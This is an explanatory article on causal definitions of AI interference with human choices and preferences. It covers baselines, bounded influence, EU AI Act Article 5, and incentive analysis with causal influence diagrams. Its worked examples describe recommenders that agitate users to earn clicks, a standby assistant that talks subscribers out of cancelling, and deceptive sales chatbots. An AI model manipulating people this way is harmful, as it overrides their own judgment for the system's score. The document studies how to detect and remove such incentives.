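# Defining interference with human choices and preferences as causal influence

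## What a causal definition of interference needs

In AI safety research, a machine interferes with a person when it changes what the person chooses or wants in a way it should not. These machines include recommender systems, which pick the posts or videos a user sees next, and chatbots that teach, advise or keep people company. To state exactly when interference occurs, some researchers use a causal method. They compare what happens when the system acts with what would have happened otherwise, and treat some or all of the difference as the system's influence.

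A usable rule against interference has to specify which influence counts, because a rule against all influence would forbid too much. Tutors are supposed to change how pupils think, and a doctor's warning is worth giving only if it might change what the patient does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that beneficial influence may be the main point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Even systems with more modest aims could not avoid all influence. Any way of choosing what to recommend will have some effect on users' preferences, according to Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

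One way to tell interference from legitimate influence is to look at how the influence works on the person. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) separate rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the person can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason. Article 5 of the EU AI Act similarly prohibits certain subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques but not lawful persuasion, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The distinction is hard to apply, though, and researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). A causal definition postpones the question of good and bad reasons and starts from something a modeller can compute, at least in principle.

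### Four blanks

A rule based on the difference between two courses of events needs four parts. The first is the protected variable, which is whatever the rule guards, such as a choice, a belief or a preference. The second is the baseline, the course of events used for comparison. The third is a measure of how far the two courses differ, and the fourth is a tolerance, the amount of difference the rule allows.

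Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, who hold that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, propose a constraint that displays all four. They write θₜ for the person's preferences at step t, π for the system's policy (the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes) and π₀ for a baseline policy. The divergence at step t is

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀] ),

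where E is an average over the ways events might unfold and d is some measure of distance. A policy is admissible if the sum of Δ(t) over all steps stays within a budget B and no single Δ(t) exceeds a cap δ. The authors deliberately leave d, π₀, B and δ open, since each of them reflects a judgment about people and about what is acceptable. Others have filled the same blanks quite differently.

| Definition or test | Protected variable | Baseline | Measure | Tolerance |
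|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanwal and Tran | Preferences | A reference policy suited to the setting | Distance between average preferences | A total budget and a cap per step |
| Carroll and colleagues (2024) | Whatever shapes the person's evaluations: preferences, beliefs, emotions | A policy of doing nothing | Whether the probabilities of different paths of change differ | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Behaviour and decisions | The decision the person would otherwise have made | Impairment of the ability to make an informed decision | Anything short of appreciable impairment and likely significant harm |
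| Akbulut and colleagues | Beliefs and actions, separately | Reading static information cards | Ratio of the odds of a change | No limit; a significance test picks out the differences |

The choice of measure can determine which changes a rule detects. Suppose a recommender drives half its users to one political extreme and half to the other, when all of them would otherwise have stayed in the middle. The average preference is unchanged, so Kanwal and Tran's divergence, taken across all users, is zero. The 2024 definition by Carroll and colleagues compares whole probability distributions, so it would detect the change. But it also detects every other change, including those a good tutor makes, because it defines influence without distinguishing good from bad. When Carroll and colleagues turned it into a ban, by requiring the system to leave the person's development exactly on the baseline,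 doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

The AI Act avoids that result with high but imprecise thresholds. It gives no numbers for "appreciable" or "significant", and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. The Act also covers only certain techniques, a condition that fits none of the four blanks. A causal definition can take account of how an effect came about only if the model includes the intermediate steps as separate variables.

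### Why choices and preferences need separate treatment

A platform can log people's choices, but nobody can observe their preferences directly. Economists usually infer preferences from choices, while other researchers ask people what they prefer. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) describe problems with both methods. People are only partly rational, so their choices are an imperfect sign of what they want, and their answers to questions may be dishonest or may depend on the wording. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment on choices under risk in which about half the subjects conveyed their preferences to an AI agent better through past choices than through written instructions. Instructions worked better for a quarter of the subjects, and there was no difference for the rest.

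Any estimate of a change in preferences therefore depends on an assumption about how preferences produce choices. In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues explicitly assume that they know the probability that a user with given preferences picks a given item from a list. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated shift may be wrong too, even if the clicks were recorded accurately.

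Influence can also affect only a person's preferences or only their choices. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro model. In the health task, participants rated their preference between two fictitious food supplements, talked to the model or read cards, and then rated their preference again. Afterwards they could give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement, or ask to consult a health adviser. More participants switched their preference when the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics than in the other groups, but neither action differed significantly between groups. In the finance task, the model changed both participants' stated allocations and their willingness to stake bonus money. The lack of a significant difference in the health task is weak evidence that behaviour did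 not change. Still, those results would have shown a violation of a rule that protected stated preferences, but not of one that protected only actions.

Interference can also change choices without changing preferences. A website that hides the cancel button, for example, changes what its customers do but not what they want. The customers can still judge the result by their original preferences, and will presumably object to it. When interference changes preferences, that standard is lost, because the person who might have complained now wants something else.

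Protecting choices also does not indirectly protect preferences. According to Franklin and colleagues, preferences shape behaviour, but behaviour also often comes first and gives rise to new preferences. A system that directly alters only a person's choice may therefore still alter what they want later.

### Structural causal models and the two-post example

A small example makes the comparison exact. A recommender shows a user one post, either political or neutral. A political post makes the user agitated, and a neutral post leaves the user calm. The chance that the user clicks depends on both the post and the mood:

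| | User agitated | User calm |
|---|---|---|
| Political post | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Neutral post | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The recommender earns one point for each click, and the neutral post is the default. The set-up is a variant of an example in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), where political or apolitical posts change a user's opinion and the designers want clicks without manipulation. The numbers are invented. Mood stands in for whatever inner state one might want to protect, and is convenient because it has only two values.

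D is the post (the recommender's decision), M is the user's mood, and C is the click, equal to 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. The post affects the click both directly and through the mood, so the causal graph has three arrows. The arrow from D to M is there because the post sets the mood, and the arrow from M to C is there because the mood affects clicking. The arrow from D to C is there because the subject of the post matters to the user whatever the mood.

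A structural causal model adds a formula to each variable in such a graph. It has four parts: the variables V, noise terms ℰ that stand for everything the modeller left out, functions F that compute each variable from its direct causes and its own noise term, and a probability distribution P over the noise. No variable may cause itself, directly or indirectly. In the example, the function for M returns "agitated" if D is political and "calm" otherwise. For C, the noise term ε can be a random number between 0 and 1, with the user clicking if ε falls below the chance in the table.

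The function for D is the recommender's policy. This recommender observes nothing about the user beforehand, so its policy comes down to one number, the probability p of showing the political post. The reward is the score attached to the outcome, here one point per click, and an optimizer is a system that searches for the policy with the highest expected reward. That expectation is 0.8p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + 0.3p, which is largest at p = 1. The optimizer shows everyone the political post and everyone ends up agitated, although the score contains no term for mood. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the full-sized version: a platform means to benefit its users, leaves "benefit" undefined and scores time spent, whereupon content that makes people angry or anxious can do well because it holds their attention. (When a graph marks which variables are decisions and which are scores,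 it becomes a causal influence diagram, the usual tool for studying incentives.)

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function in place. This differs from observing that X = x. In Levine's example, seeing smoke makes a fire more likely, but producing smoke with a smoke machine need not. The two-post example shows the same difference. If the recommender chooses between the posts by tossing a fair coin, the calm users in its records click half the time, because they are exactly the users who saw the neutral post. Now suppose an intervention makes every user calm, whichever post they see. Half see the political post and click with probability 0.3, and half see the neutral post and click with probability 0.5, so the click rate under do(M = calm) is 0.4. The records alone cannot reveal this rate, because they contain no calm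 users who saw the political post.

The total effect of the political post on clicks is the difference between two interventions on D:

E[C under do(D = political)] − E[C under do(D = neutral)] = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) also compare an action with a default action in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. If the default is the neutral post, the political post raises the chance of a click by 0.3 and the chance of agitation from 0 to 1. With a tolerance of 0.4, a rule limiting influence on clicks would allow the political post, but a rule limiting influence on mood would not.

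A counterfactual describes what one person would have done on one occasion under the other post, given what actually happened, whereas an interventional average describes a population. Computing it means holding the person's noise, ε, fixed and changing only the intervention. A user with ε = 0.6 clicks on the political post, because 0.6 is below 0.8, but would not have clicked on the neutral one, because 0.6 is above 0.5. Under the lottery, the post changes the choice of every user whose ε lies between 0.5 and 0.8, which is 30 percent of users.

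That percentage depends on the lottery, and other models fit the same click rates. Suppose 50 percent of users would click only on the political post, 20 percent only on the neutral post and 30 percent on either. The click rates are still 0.8 and 0.5 and the total effect is still 0.3, but now the post changes the choice of 70 percent of users. No experiment can show which model is right, because nobody can observe how the same person would respond to each post under identical conditions. So a rule about how many people's choices a system has altered needs stronger assumptions than a rule about average click rates, and the average effect may be much smaller than the share of people whose choices changed.

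Counterfactuals can also be nested, with one hypothetical inside another. Let M_neutral be the mood the user would have had after the neutral post. C_(political, M_neutral) then represents how likely the user would be to click on the political post while in that mood. This combination, a political post with none of its effect on mood, never occurs in the example, but the model's table still gives the probability as 0.3. (The total effect is also 0.3, but only by coincidence.) Everitt and colleagues use nested counterfactuals to trace an effect along one route at a time. The total effect can't separate these routes because it combines clicks that come from interest in the subject with clicks that come from agitation.

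## Influence as departure from what would have happened anyway

The simplest causal definition of influence compares a system with one that does nothing and counts any difference as influence. Carroll and colleagues (2024) state this definition using a model they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent moves through a series of states by choosing actions, and one fixed reward function scores every move. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how the person would score a move. This cognitive state can change at each step, and the system's actions can change it.

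Over H steps the person follows a path ξ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}), and each policy makes some paths more likely than others. The inaction policy, π_noop, takes a "do nothing" action at every step. A policy π influences the person if

P(ξ under π) ≠ P(ξ under π_noop).

Even a tiny departure from the default meets this condition. In the two-post example, where the neutral post is the default, a recommender that shows the political post to one user in a million has influence. Timing matters because the comparison covers whole paths. If someone would have taken up chess in June, and an app gets them to do so in May, the app has influenced them even though they would have taken it up anyway. A policy can also change the paths without changing the odds at any single step. Suppose a listener, left alone, has an even chance of preferring jazz or folk and then keeps that preference for good. A recommender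 that makes the preference flip at random every week leaves the chance of jazz at one half in any given week, but it still influences the listener. Nobody could verify from data that a real system has no influence in this sense, because a statistical test can fail to find a difference but can't prove that there is none.

Even if the two distributions are exactly equal, the system may still have changed people. Suppose each user's mood tomorrow depends on a coin toss, and a system reverses every result. Each user ends up in the opposite mood, but half are still happy and half unhappy, so the distributions match. As the earlier lottery model showed, the probabilities that the definition compares don't determine what would have happened to a particular person.

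What counts as influence also depends heavily on what θ includes. If an assistant serves breakfast, the user stops wanting breakfast, and a method that learns preferences from behaviour may record this as a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues think that fullness and corrected beliefs should generally not count as changes of reward, but in their model this depends on the learning method the designers use.

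The model can't distinguish good influence from bad either. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. In another, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and a training app can make her energetic by nudging her to exercise. Both people at first score inaction at 10 and the system's action at −100. After the change, both score inaction at −100 and the action at 100. The two models are mathematically identical, so no rule based only on their structure can forbid the first system and allow the second.

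### Choosing the baseline

In the model, doing nothing is one of the available actions. A real news app has no obvious equivalent, since it must show its stories in some order. According to Carroll and colleagues, researchers who study how much a platform's ranking amplifies certain content most often use a reverse chronological feed as the baseline. Others use a different recommender, no platform at all, or random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues used in their 2022 experiments.

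The choice of default can reverse the verdict on whether a system influences its users. One of the 2024 examples describes a site that can serve either ordinary news or clickbait, which earns clicks but leaves users disillusioned with the site. The authors treat news as the default because a site that ranks posts by votes would probably serve it, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, a site that disillusioned all its users would count as having no influence on them, while a site that kept their trust would count as influencing them.

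Each of the common baselines produces errors in both directions:

| Baseline | Harmless influence that counts as interference | Interference that the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | A training app gets a willing user to exercise more | A site whose default is clickbait disillusions its users |
| The person's starting preferences | A child outgrows picture books during a year with a reading app | An app keeps reviving a belief that its user was about to drop |
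| A random system | A recipe site gives vegetarians the dishes they ask for, and their tastes develop | A store that stocks mostly gambling games promotes them as often as chance would |
| A trusted policy, such as an audited earlier version | A new version corrects outdated health advice, and users change their minds | A new version makes users as angry as the trusted one did |
| A human in the same role | A patient tutoring program gives a pupil a liking for algebra that a human tutor would not have | A sales chatbot pressures customers just as the human staff did |

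Starting preferences make an especially poor baseline over long periods, because people change on their own. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that adolescents care more about novelty and the approval of their peers, while older people give more weight to emotional stability and close relationships. If we compared users with their starting point, we would attribute to an app changes that came from growing up. We would also miss what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, in which a system unnaturally keeps a person's preferences where they are. In their example, Bob may already believe in conspiracy theories when he first uses the system, but he would return to his earlier views if left alone. A system built to satisfy his initial preferences keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he happens to lose his belief, it converts him again. Bob barely changes from his starting point, but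 his views end up completely different from what they would have been without the system.

Random recommenders, trusted policies and human professionals also influence people, so a comparison with any of them measures only the additional influence. That may suit a school deciding whether to replace a tutor with a program, but not someone who wants to know how much an app has changed them. Such a comparison also leaves out scale, since a chatbot that is no pushier than a human salesperson may talk to millions of customers.

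Using a trusted policy as the baseline causes a further problem if the developer updates it with every release. Suppose each new version may shift users' preferences by at most 0.05 relative to the previous one. After ten releases, the total shift can reach 0.5 without any version breaking the rule. Keeping the original version as a permanent baseline would prevent this, but as that version ages, it becomes less informative about what people would want today.

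### Dependence, overdetermination and standby intervention

Inaction can be ambiguous even when everyone agrees that it is the baseline. Suppose a person has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for two years. Their loneliness, on a ten-point scale, is 2 with the chatbot, would be 7 if the company withdrew it, and would have been 3 if they had never used it. If inaction means that the chatbot goes silent today, its normal service lowers loneliness by 5 points, and withdrawing it has no influence because withdrawal is the baseline. If inaction means that the chatbot never existed, normal service lowers loneliness by only 1 point, and withdrawal raises it by 4.

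In a DR-MDP, what counts as influence depends on the starting point the modeller chooses. If a system has already influenced someone for two years, a model that starts today treats that influence as part of the person's initial state. The same ambiguity affects experiments. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which removing access to Facebook before the 2018 American election reduced news consumption and political polarisation and raised reported well-being. The study is good evidence of what happens when existing users stop, but not of what they would have been like had they never joined.

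The company's power over the chatbot's user is easier to see in terms of possible influence. Carroll and colleagues call a person's reward uninfluenceable if every policy open to the system would produce the same distribution of paths as inaction. The user's reward fails this condition because serving the user and staying silent lead to different paths. This is true whatever starting time the modeller chooses, although that choice changes the measured amount of actual influence.

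Other difficulties arise when several systems push a user in the same direction. Suppose two video apps, A and B, both promote a political party to the same user, and either would be enough to win the user over. Removing just one app makes no difference, because the other still wins the user over. Philosophers call such an effect overdetermined. Each company could truthfully report that its app had no influence, although removing both apps would have left the user's politics unchanged. If A can only promote the party or stay silent, it does not even have possible influence while B is running. Together, though, the apps have both possible and actual influence.

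Comparing whole paths helps a little here. If A wins the user over in March and B would have done so only in June, then A is responsible for three months of earlier support. When the timing is the same, a regulator could switch off both apps in the baseline and measure their joint influence, but would then need another rule for dividing the responsibility. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 definition of actual causation instead lets the modeller test A in a situation where B is off, so that A makes a difference and counts as a cause. Halpern and Pearl limit which situations the modeller can use, because almost any system would have made a difference in some imaginable situation, and a test without limits would detect possible influence rather than actual influence.

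The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a stranger case in his 1969 paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. Black wants Jones to do something and will force him only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never acts. Frankfurt used this case to argue that people can be responsible for an action even when they could not have done otherwise. For a definition of interference, the question is whether Black influenced Jones.

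An AI assistant could play Black's part. Suppose it watches subscribers decide whether to renew, and talks anyone leaning towards cancelling into wanting to renew. Without the assistant, 90 percent would want to renew. With it on standby, 100 percent do. The two distributions differ, so the assistant's policy influences subscribers in Carroll and colleagues' sense. But the assistant did nothing to nine out of ten subscribers, who would still have wanted to renew without it if everything else about them were held fixed. If all subscribers happened to lean towards renewing, the distributions would match and the policy would have no influence in that sense, even though none of them could have ended up wanting to cancel.

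Testing for possible influence would identify this assistant, but also every other assistant persuasive enough to do the same, including those that would never try. A more precise test intervenes on the subscriber instead of the system. If a subscriber's initial leaning is set to "cancel", they end up wanting to cancel under inaction, but wanting to stay when the assistant is on standby. The assistant has removed the subscriber's control over the outcome, even if it hasn't changed the outcome. A separate requirement from Kanwal and Tran comes closer to capturing this loss. They ask systems that are unsure what a person wants to preserve the person's empowerment, meaning how strongly the person's own actions affect what happens next.

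### Bounded influence

For influence itself, Kanwal and Tran replace the demand for exact equality with a limit. Their concern is large or rapid change that the system mainly drives, especially when it leaves people worse off. They give the example of a recommender that aims for immediate enjoyment and shows more and more short, fast videos, until its users lose patience with anything longer. The constraint limits the divergence Δ(t) from the previous section, both in total and at each step:

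Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

The baseline may be minimal intervention or, for an educational program, what a human tutor would do. The distance measure depends on how the modeller represents preferences. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance works for a list of numbers. For probability distributions over actions or rankings, the authors suggest measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If nobody can observe the preferences, one can compare the choices people would make in a fixed situation.

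Kanwal and Tran intend the cap δ to limit the speed of change, but it applies to Δ(t), which measures how far the person is from the baseline at step t, not how far they moved during that step. The rule therefore allows a system to push someone all the way to the cap in a single step. To limit speed, it would have to restrict how much Δ(t) can grow from one step to the next.

The cumulative budget also penalizes lasting changes, because they use up some of it at every step. Let B be 1 and δ be 0.2. A shift of 0.05 that lasts for 30 steps adds up to 1.5 and breaks the rule, while a shift of 0.2 that disappears after 4 steps adds up to 0.8 and passes. If the baseline is minimal intervention, a lesson that the pupil remembers uses more of the budget than one that the pupil forgets. This may be right for a recommender, where lasting changes are more worrying, but it is a strange way to treat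 a teacher.

Setting B and δ to zero would not recover Carroll and colleagues' definition either, because only the average preferences would have to match. The proposal's main advantage is that designers can adjust how much influence to allow, instead of having to forbid all of it or allow any amount. The paper also accepts that a baseline of no intervention does not work when a person's existing course is itself harmful, as with addiction or violence. Stepping in may then do more for the person's agency than leaving them alone.

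### The counterfactual in Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law already contains a test of this general kind. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act concerns systems that cause people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", in the current wording given by *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices uses nearly the same words about consumers' purchases.

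A changed decision is not enough to break the law. The system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Their objective or effect must be to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. That impairment must lead to the different decision, in a way that causes significant harm to someone or is reasonably likely to. The article thus describes a causal chain:

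technique → impaired ability to decide → different decision → significant harm.

The article does not specify the baseline. Suppose 5 percent of people would buy a risky investment without a chatbot, 20 percent buy it after talking to an honest chatbot, and 26 percent buy it after talking to a deceptive one. Compared with no chatbot, the deceptive one raises purchases by 21 percentage points, but 15 of those points come from simply telling people about the investment. Comparing the deceptive chatbot with the honest one isolates the 6 points due to deception. The second comparison seems to fit the article better, since the article prohibits particular techniques and not chatbots in general.

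The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. This is a weaker requirement than certainty about what one person would have done otherwise. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to a Commission official cited in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*.

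The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, and this year's amending regulation did not change it. The regulation only adds to Article 5, banning AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or that make child sexual abuse material (Council of the EU, 2026). It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and the new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

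The most direct way to show what users would have done without a suspect technique would be a randomised trial that gives some users the system with the technique and others the same system without it. Regulators could hardly expose people to significant harm for a trial, but companies often run such comparisons themselves, and their records could serve as evidence. A staggered launch might also help. Switching the system off for existing users would be less useful, because the results would mix the effect of the technique with the effects of withdrawal.

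A trial provides weaker evidence about individuals than about groups. In the investment example, at most 20 of every 26 people who bought from the deceptive chatbot would also have bought from the honest one, so at least 6 in 26, or 23 percent, bought because of the deception. The true share could be as high as 100 percent, since the honest chatbot might have attracted entirely different buyers. If deception never deters anyone from buying, the share is exactly 23 percent. The trial would therefore prove that the deception changed some decisions in the group, but not that it probably changed a given buyer's decision. Purchase rates alone could establish the latter only if the deceptive chatbot more than doubled them. The article's reference to "a group of persons" may therefore matter a great deal in practice.

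Because the prohibition includes the word "objective", it may also apply before anyone can show that a decision changed, if a company deploys a deceptive technique in order to distort decisions and significant harm is reasonably likely. Design documents and internal tests would then be the main evidence. The prohibition might also cover the standby assistant, although a court would first have to accept that a system "deploys" a technique it holds in reserve.

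The prohibition is harder to apply to slow influence. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised a draft of the article for protecting behaviour but not preferences. A system could distort what someone wants now and change what they do only much later. They proposed adding preferences to the prohibition, but the wording in force still refers only to behaviour. The later decision might count as one that the person would not otherwise have taken, but by then the person may be well informed, able to reason, and simply want something different. That makes it hard to show that their ability to decide was impaired.

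The AI Act covers harm that accumulates over time, but Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that it will prevent the harm of a therapy chatbot that reinforces a user's low mood over weeks, months or years of seemingly insignificant conversations. Removing any one of those conversations might change nothing, just as removing one of the two video apps changed nothing. To find the influence, a court would have to compare the whole series of conversations with what would have happened without any of them, or if the chatbot had answered differently throughout.

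## Having an incentive to change what people want

Comparing a system with a baseline shows whether it influences people, but not whether its score depends on that influence. Suppose two news apps shift their readers' politics by the same amount. One does so by accident, and the other earns more clicks from readers whose politics have shifted. The second app is more worrying, because optimizing it better for clicks would probably shift opinions further. Everitt and colleagues therefore define influence by what an agent can gain from it, and specify when an agent can change its score through a particular variable, such as a user's opinions.

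This definition needs no default, because an incentive depends only on how the system's best choice compares with its other choices. The verdict on the site that could serve either news or clickbait did need one, since it depended on which of the two counted as doing nothing. Designers can also look for incentives before they build anything. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) points out that incentives can be used to predict, imperfectly, what an agent will do without any knowledge of its inner workings, provided that it is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals.

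### Causal influence diagrams

The definition uses a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes, drawn as rectangles, represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, have no outgoing arrows, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of their values. Structure nodes represent all the other variables. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

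In the two-post example, the post D is a decision node, the mood M is a structure node and the click C is a utility node. No arrow enters D, because the recommender observes nothing about the user. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, by contrast, the user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the recommender uses to choose posts. The posts and the original opinions together determine the user's influenced opinions, which, together with the posts, determine the clicks.

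A structural causal influence model adds a formula and a noise term to each node in the diagram except the decision. The agent's policy supplies the decision's formula, which makes the model an ordinary structural causal model. But some conclusions follow from the arrows alone, which is useful because nobody knows the exact formula by which posts change opinions.

### The definition and the two-post example

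Let U be the total score, o what the agent observes before it decides, and d a decision it could take. In a model with one decision, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*,

E[ U_(X_d) | o ] ≠ E[ U | o ],

where both averages assume that the agent follows π*. The left side contains a nested counterfactual. X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. U_(X_d) is the score that would result if X took that value while the agent's actual choice still affected the score by every other route. If this replacement changes the expected score, the agent's effect on X matters to how well it does. Carey and colleagues' earlier version makes explicit that a single alternative d is enough, in a single situation that can actually arise.

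*Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) offers a more intuitive reading, in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. There is an incentive on X if the first copy makes a difference to the score.

In the two-post example, the optimal policy is to show the political post, which gets 0.8 clicks on average. The alternative d is to show the neutral post. In the nested counterfactual, the recommender shows the political post, but mood is what it would have been under the neutral post, and the average is 0.3 clicks. Because the two averages differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on mood.

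Switching from the neutral to the political post raises the click rate by 0.3 in total, which is the sum of two effects. For a user who stays calm, the switch lowers the click rate from 0.5 to 0.3, a loss of 0.2. Agitation then raises it from 0.3 to 0.8, a gain of 0.5. Users who stayed calm would prefer the neutral post, so the recommender shows the political one only because it agitates users.

Because the definition is conditional on what the agent observes, it also covers the standby assistant that talks subscribers out of cancelling. If the assistant is scored on the number of renewals, it has an incentive to change what a subscriber wants whenever it observes that the subscriber is leaning towards cancelling, but not when the subscriber would renew anyway.

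An incentive of this kind is not always bad. A tutoring program scored on its pupils' exam marks has an instrumental control incentive on their understanding, which the program is meant to improve. The definition identifies the variables through which a system can affect its score, but the designers still have to decide which of them the system should not influence.

### The path test

Everitt and colleagues prove that at least one set of formulas compatible with a diagram produces an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when the diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. In the two-post example, the path is D → M → C.

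The test is sound, meaning that it never misses an incentive. If no path leads from the decision through X to the score, then either no path leads from the decision to X, or none leads from X to the score. In the first case, a different decision would leave X unchanged, so X_d equals X. In the second, a different value of X would leave the score unchanged. Either way, replacing X with X_d doesn't change the score, whatever values the noise terms take.

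The converse, completeness, is that wherever the path exists, some set of formulas produces an incentive. Carey (2024) proves this in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* by constructing an example. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The best choice is 1, which earns a score of 1. Replacing X with the value it would have had under the choice 0 makes the rest of the path 0, so the score falls to 0. Therefore, no test based on the arrows alone could correctly rule out an incentive for more variables than this one does.

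If the diagram is right, finding no path proves that there is no incentive, but finding a path shows only that there could be one. The click rates below all fit the same three-arrow diagram. Each pair gives the rate for an agitated user first, then for a calm one.

| Variant | Political post | Neutral post | Best post | Clicks after replacing the mood | Incentive on mood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
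| Original example | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Political | 0.8 becomes 0.3 | Yes |
| Mood matters only for neutral posts | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.6 / 0.5 | Political | 0.8 stays 0.8 | No |
| Agitation costs clicks | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Political | 0.6 becomes 0.9 | Yes |
| Near tie | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.79 / 0.79 | Political | 0.8 becomes 0.3 | Yes |
| Exact tie | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.8 | Either | Depends on the post | No |

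When agitation reduces clicks, the recommender still agitates its users, because the political post is interesting enough to make up for the loss. This recommender would do better with calm users, but it still has an incentive under the definition, which requires only that the score change, in either direction. An instrumental control incentive shows that a variable is worth controlling, but not whether the system benefits from the particular change it causes.

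In the exact tie, showing the neutral post is also optimal, and its click rate doesn't depend on mood. The definition requires the score to change under every optimal policy, so there is no incentive. But a recommender that agitates everyone is still optimal, so its objective gives it no reason to avoid doing so.

The near tie shows that the definition reveals little about the strength of an incentive. Replacing the mood loses the recommender 0.5 clicks in both the original example and the near tie. But if something kept all users calm, the recommender would switch to the neutral post and lose 0.3 clicks per user in the original example and only 0.01 in the near tie. The second calculation, which lets the system choose again, is a better guide to how much it gains from agitating people. The path test is even less informative because it returns only yes or no, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge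 that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives.

Testing variables one at a time can miss an incentive. Suppose the political post makes users both angry and afraid, and either feeling is enough to keep the click rate at 0.8. Replacing only one feeling doesn't change the click rate, so by the definition the recommender has no incentive to change either. The example of the two video apps has the same problem. Carey extends the definition to sets of variables, so a designer can replace both feelings together and see the click rate fall. The path test is less prone to this error because it would identify each feeling separately.

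### Value of control

Economists and decision theorists already had a related concept. A variable has value of control if the agent could achieve a higher expected score by setting that variable as it liked. Formally, X has value of control if

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g],

where g is a new formula for X that the agent gets to choose. The definition ignores whether the agent has any means of affecting X. As Carey and colleagues observe of an earlier framework built on this idea, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even with no way of bringing that about.

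The graphical test for value of control first removes the arrows from observations that an optimal policy can ignore. It then requires a directed path from X to the score, but not one from the decision to X. In Everitt and colleagues' recommender diagram, the user's original opinions pass this test because different opinions might have brought more clicks. They fail the test for an instrumental control incentive because no post can change the opinions a user had before seeing it. A designer who used value of control to check for manipulation would therefore get a false alarm here, though it may still be a useful warning about what could happen if the system later gained new powers.

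Everitt and colleagues describe the instrumental control incentive as a refinement of value of control, restricted to variables that the agent can influence. This is true of the graphical tests, since any variable that passes the test for an instrumental control incentive also passes the test for value of control. Once the model has specific numbers, however, a variable can have an instrumental control incentive but no value of control. Value of control measures what extra control would add, so it can be zero when a system is already manipulating people as effectively as possible. In the two-post example, the recommender already achieves the highest click rate in the table, 0.8, by showing the political post. Setting moods directly would add nothing, so mood has no value of control even though there is an instrumental control incentive on it.

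### The frozen preference model

Under the path test, a designer can remove an incentive by changing the objective so that the path disappears. Everitt and colleagues propose scoring the recommender on clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of on real clicks. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the score. A direct path from the posts to the predicted clicks remains, so the recommender still has a reason to show people what they like.

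Farquhar and colleagues call this design a frozen preference model and treat it as a special case of path-specific objectives, which exclude from the score any effect that passes through a protected variable. If the user in the two-post example starts out calm, the frozen model predicts 0.3 clicks for the political post and 0.5 for the neutral one, so the recommender shows the neutral post. The real click rate falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

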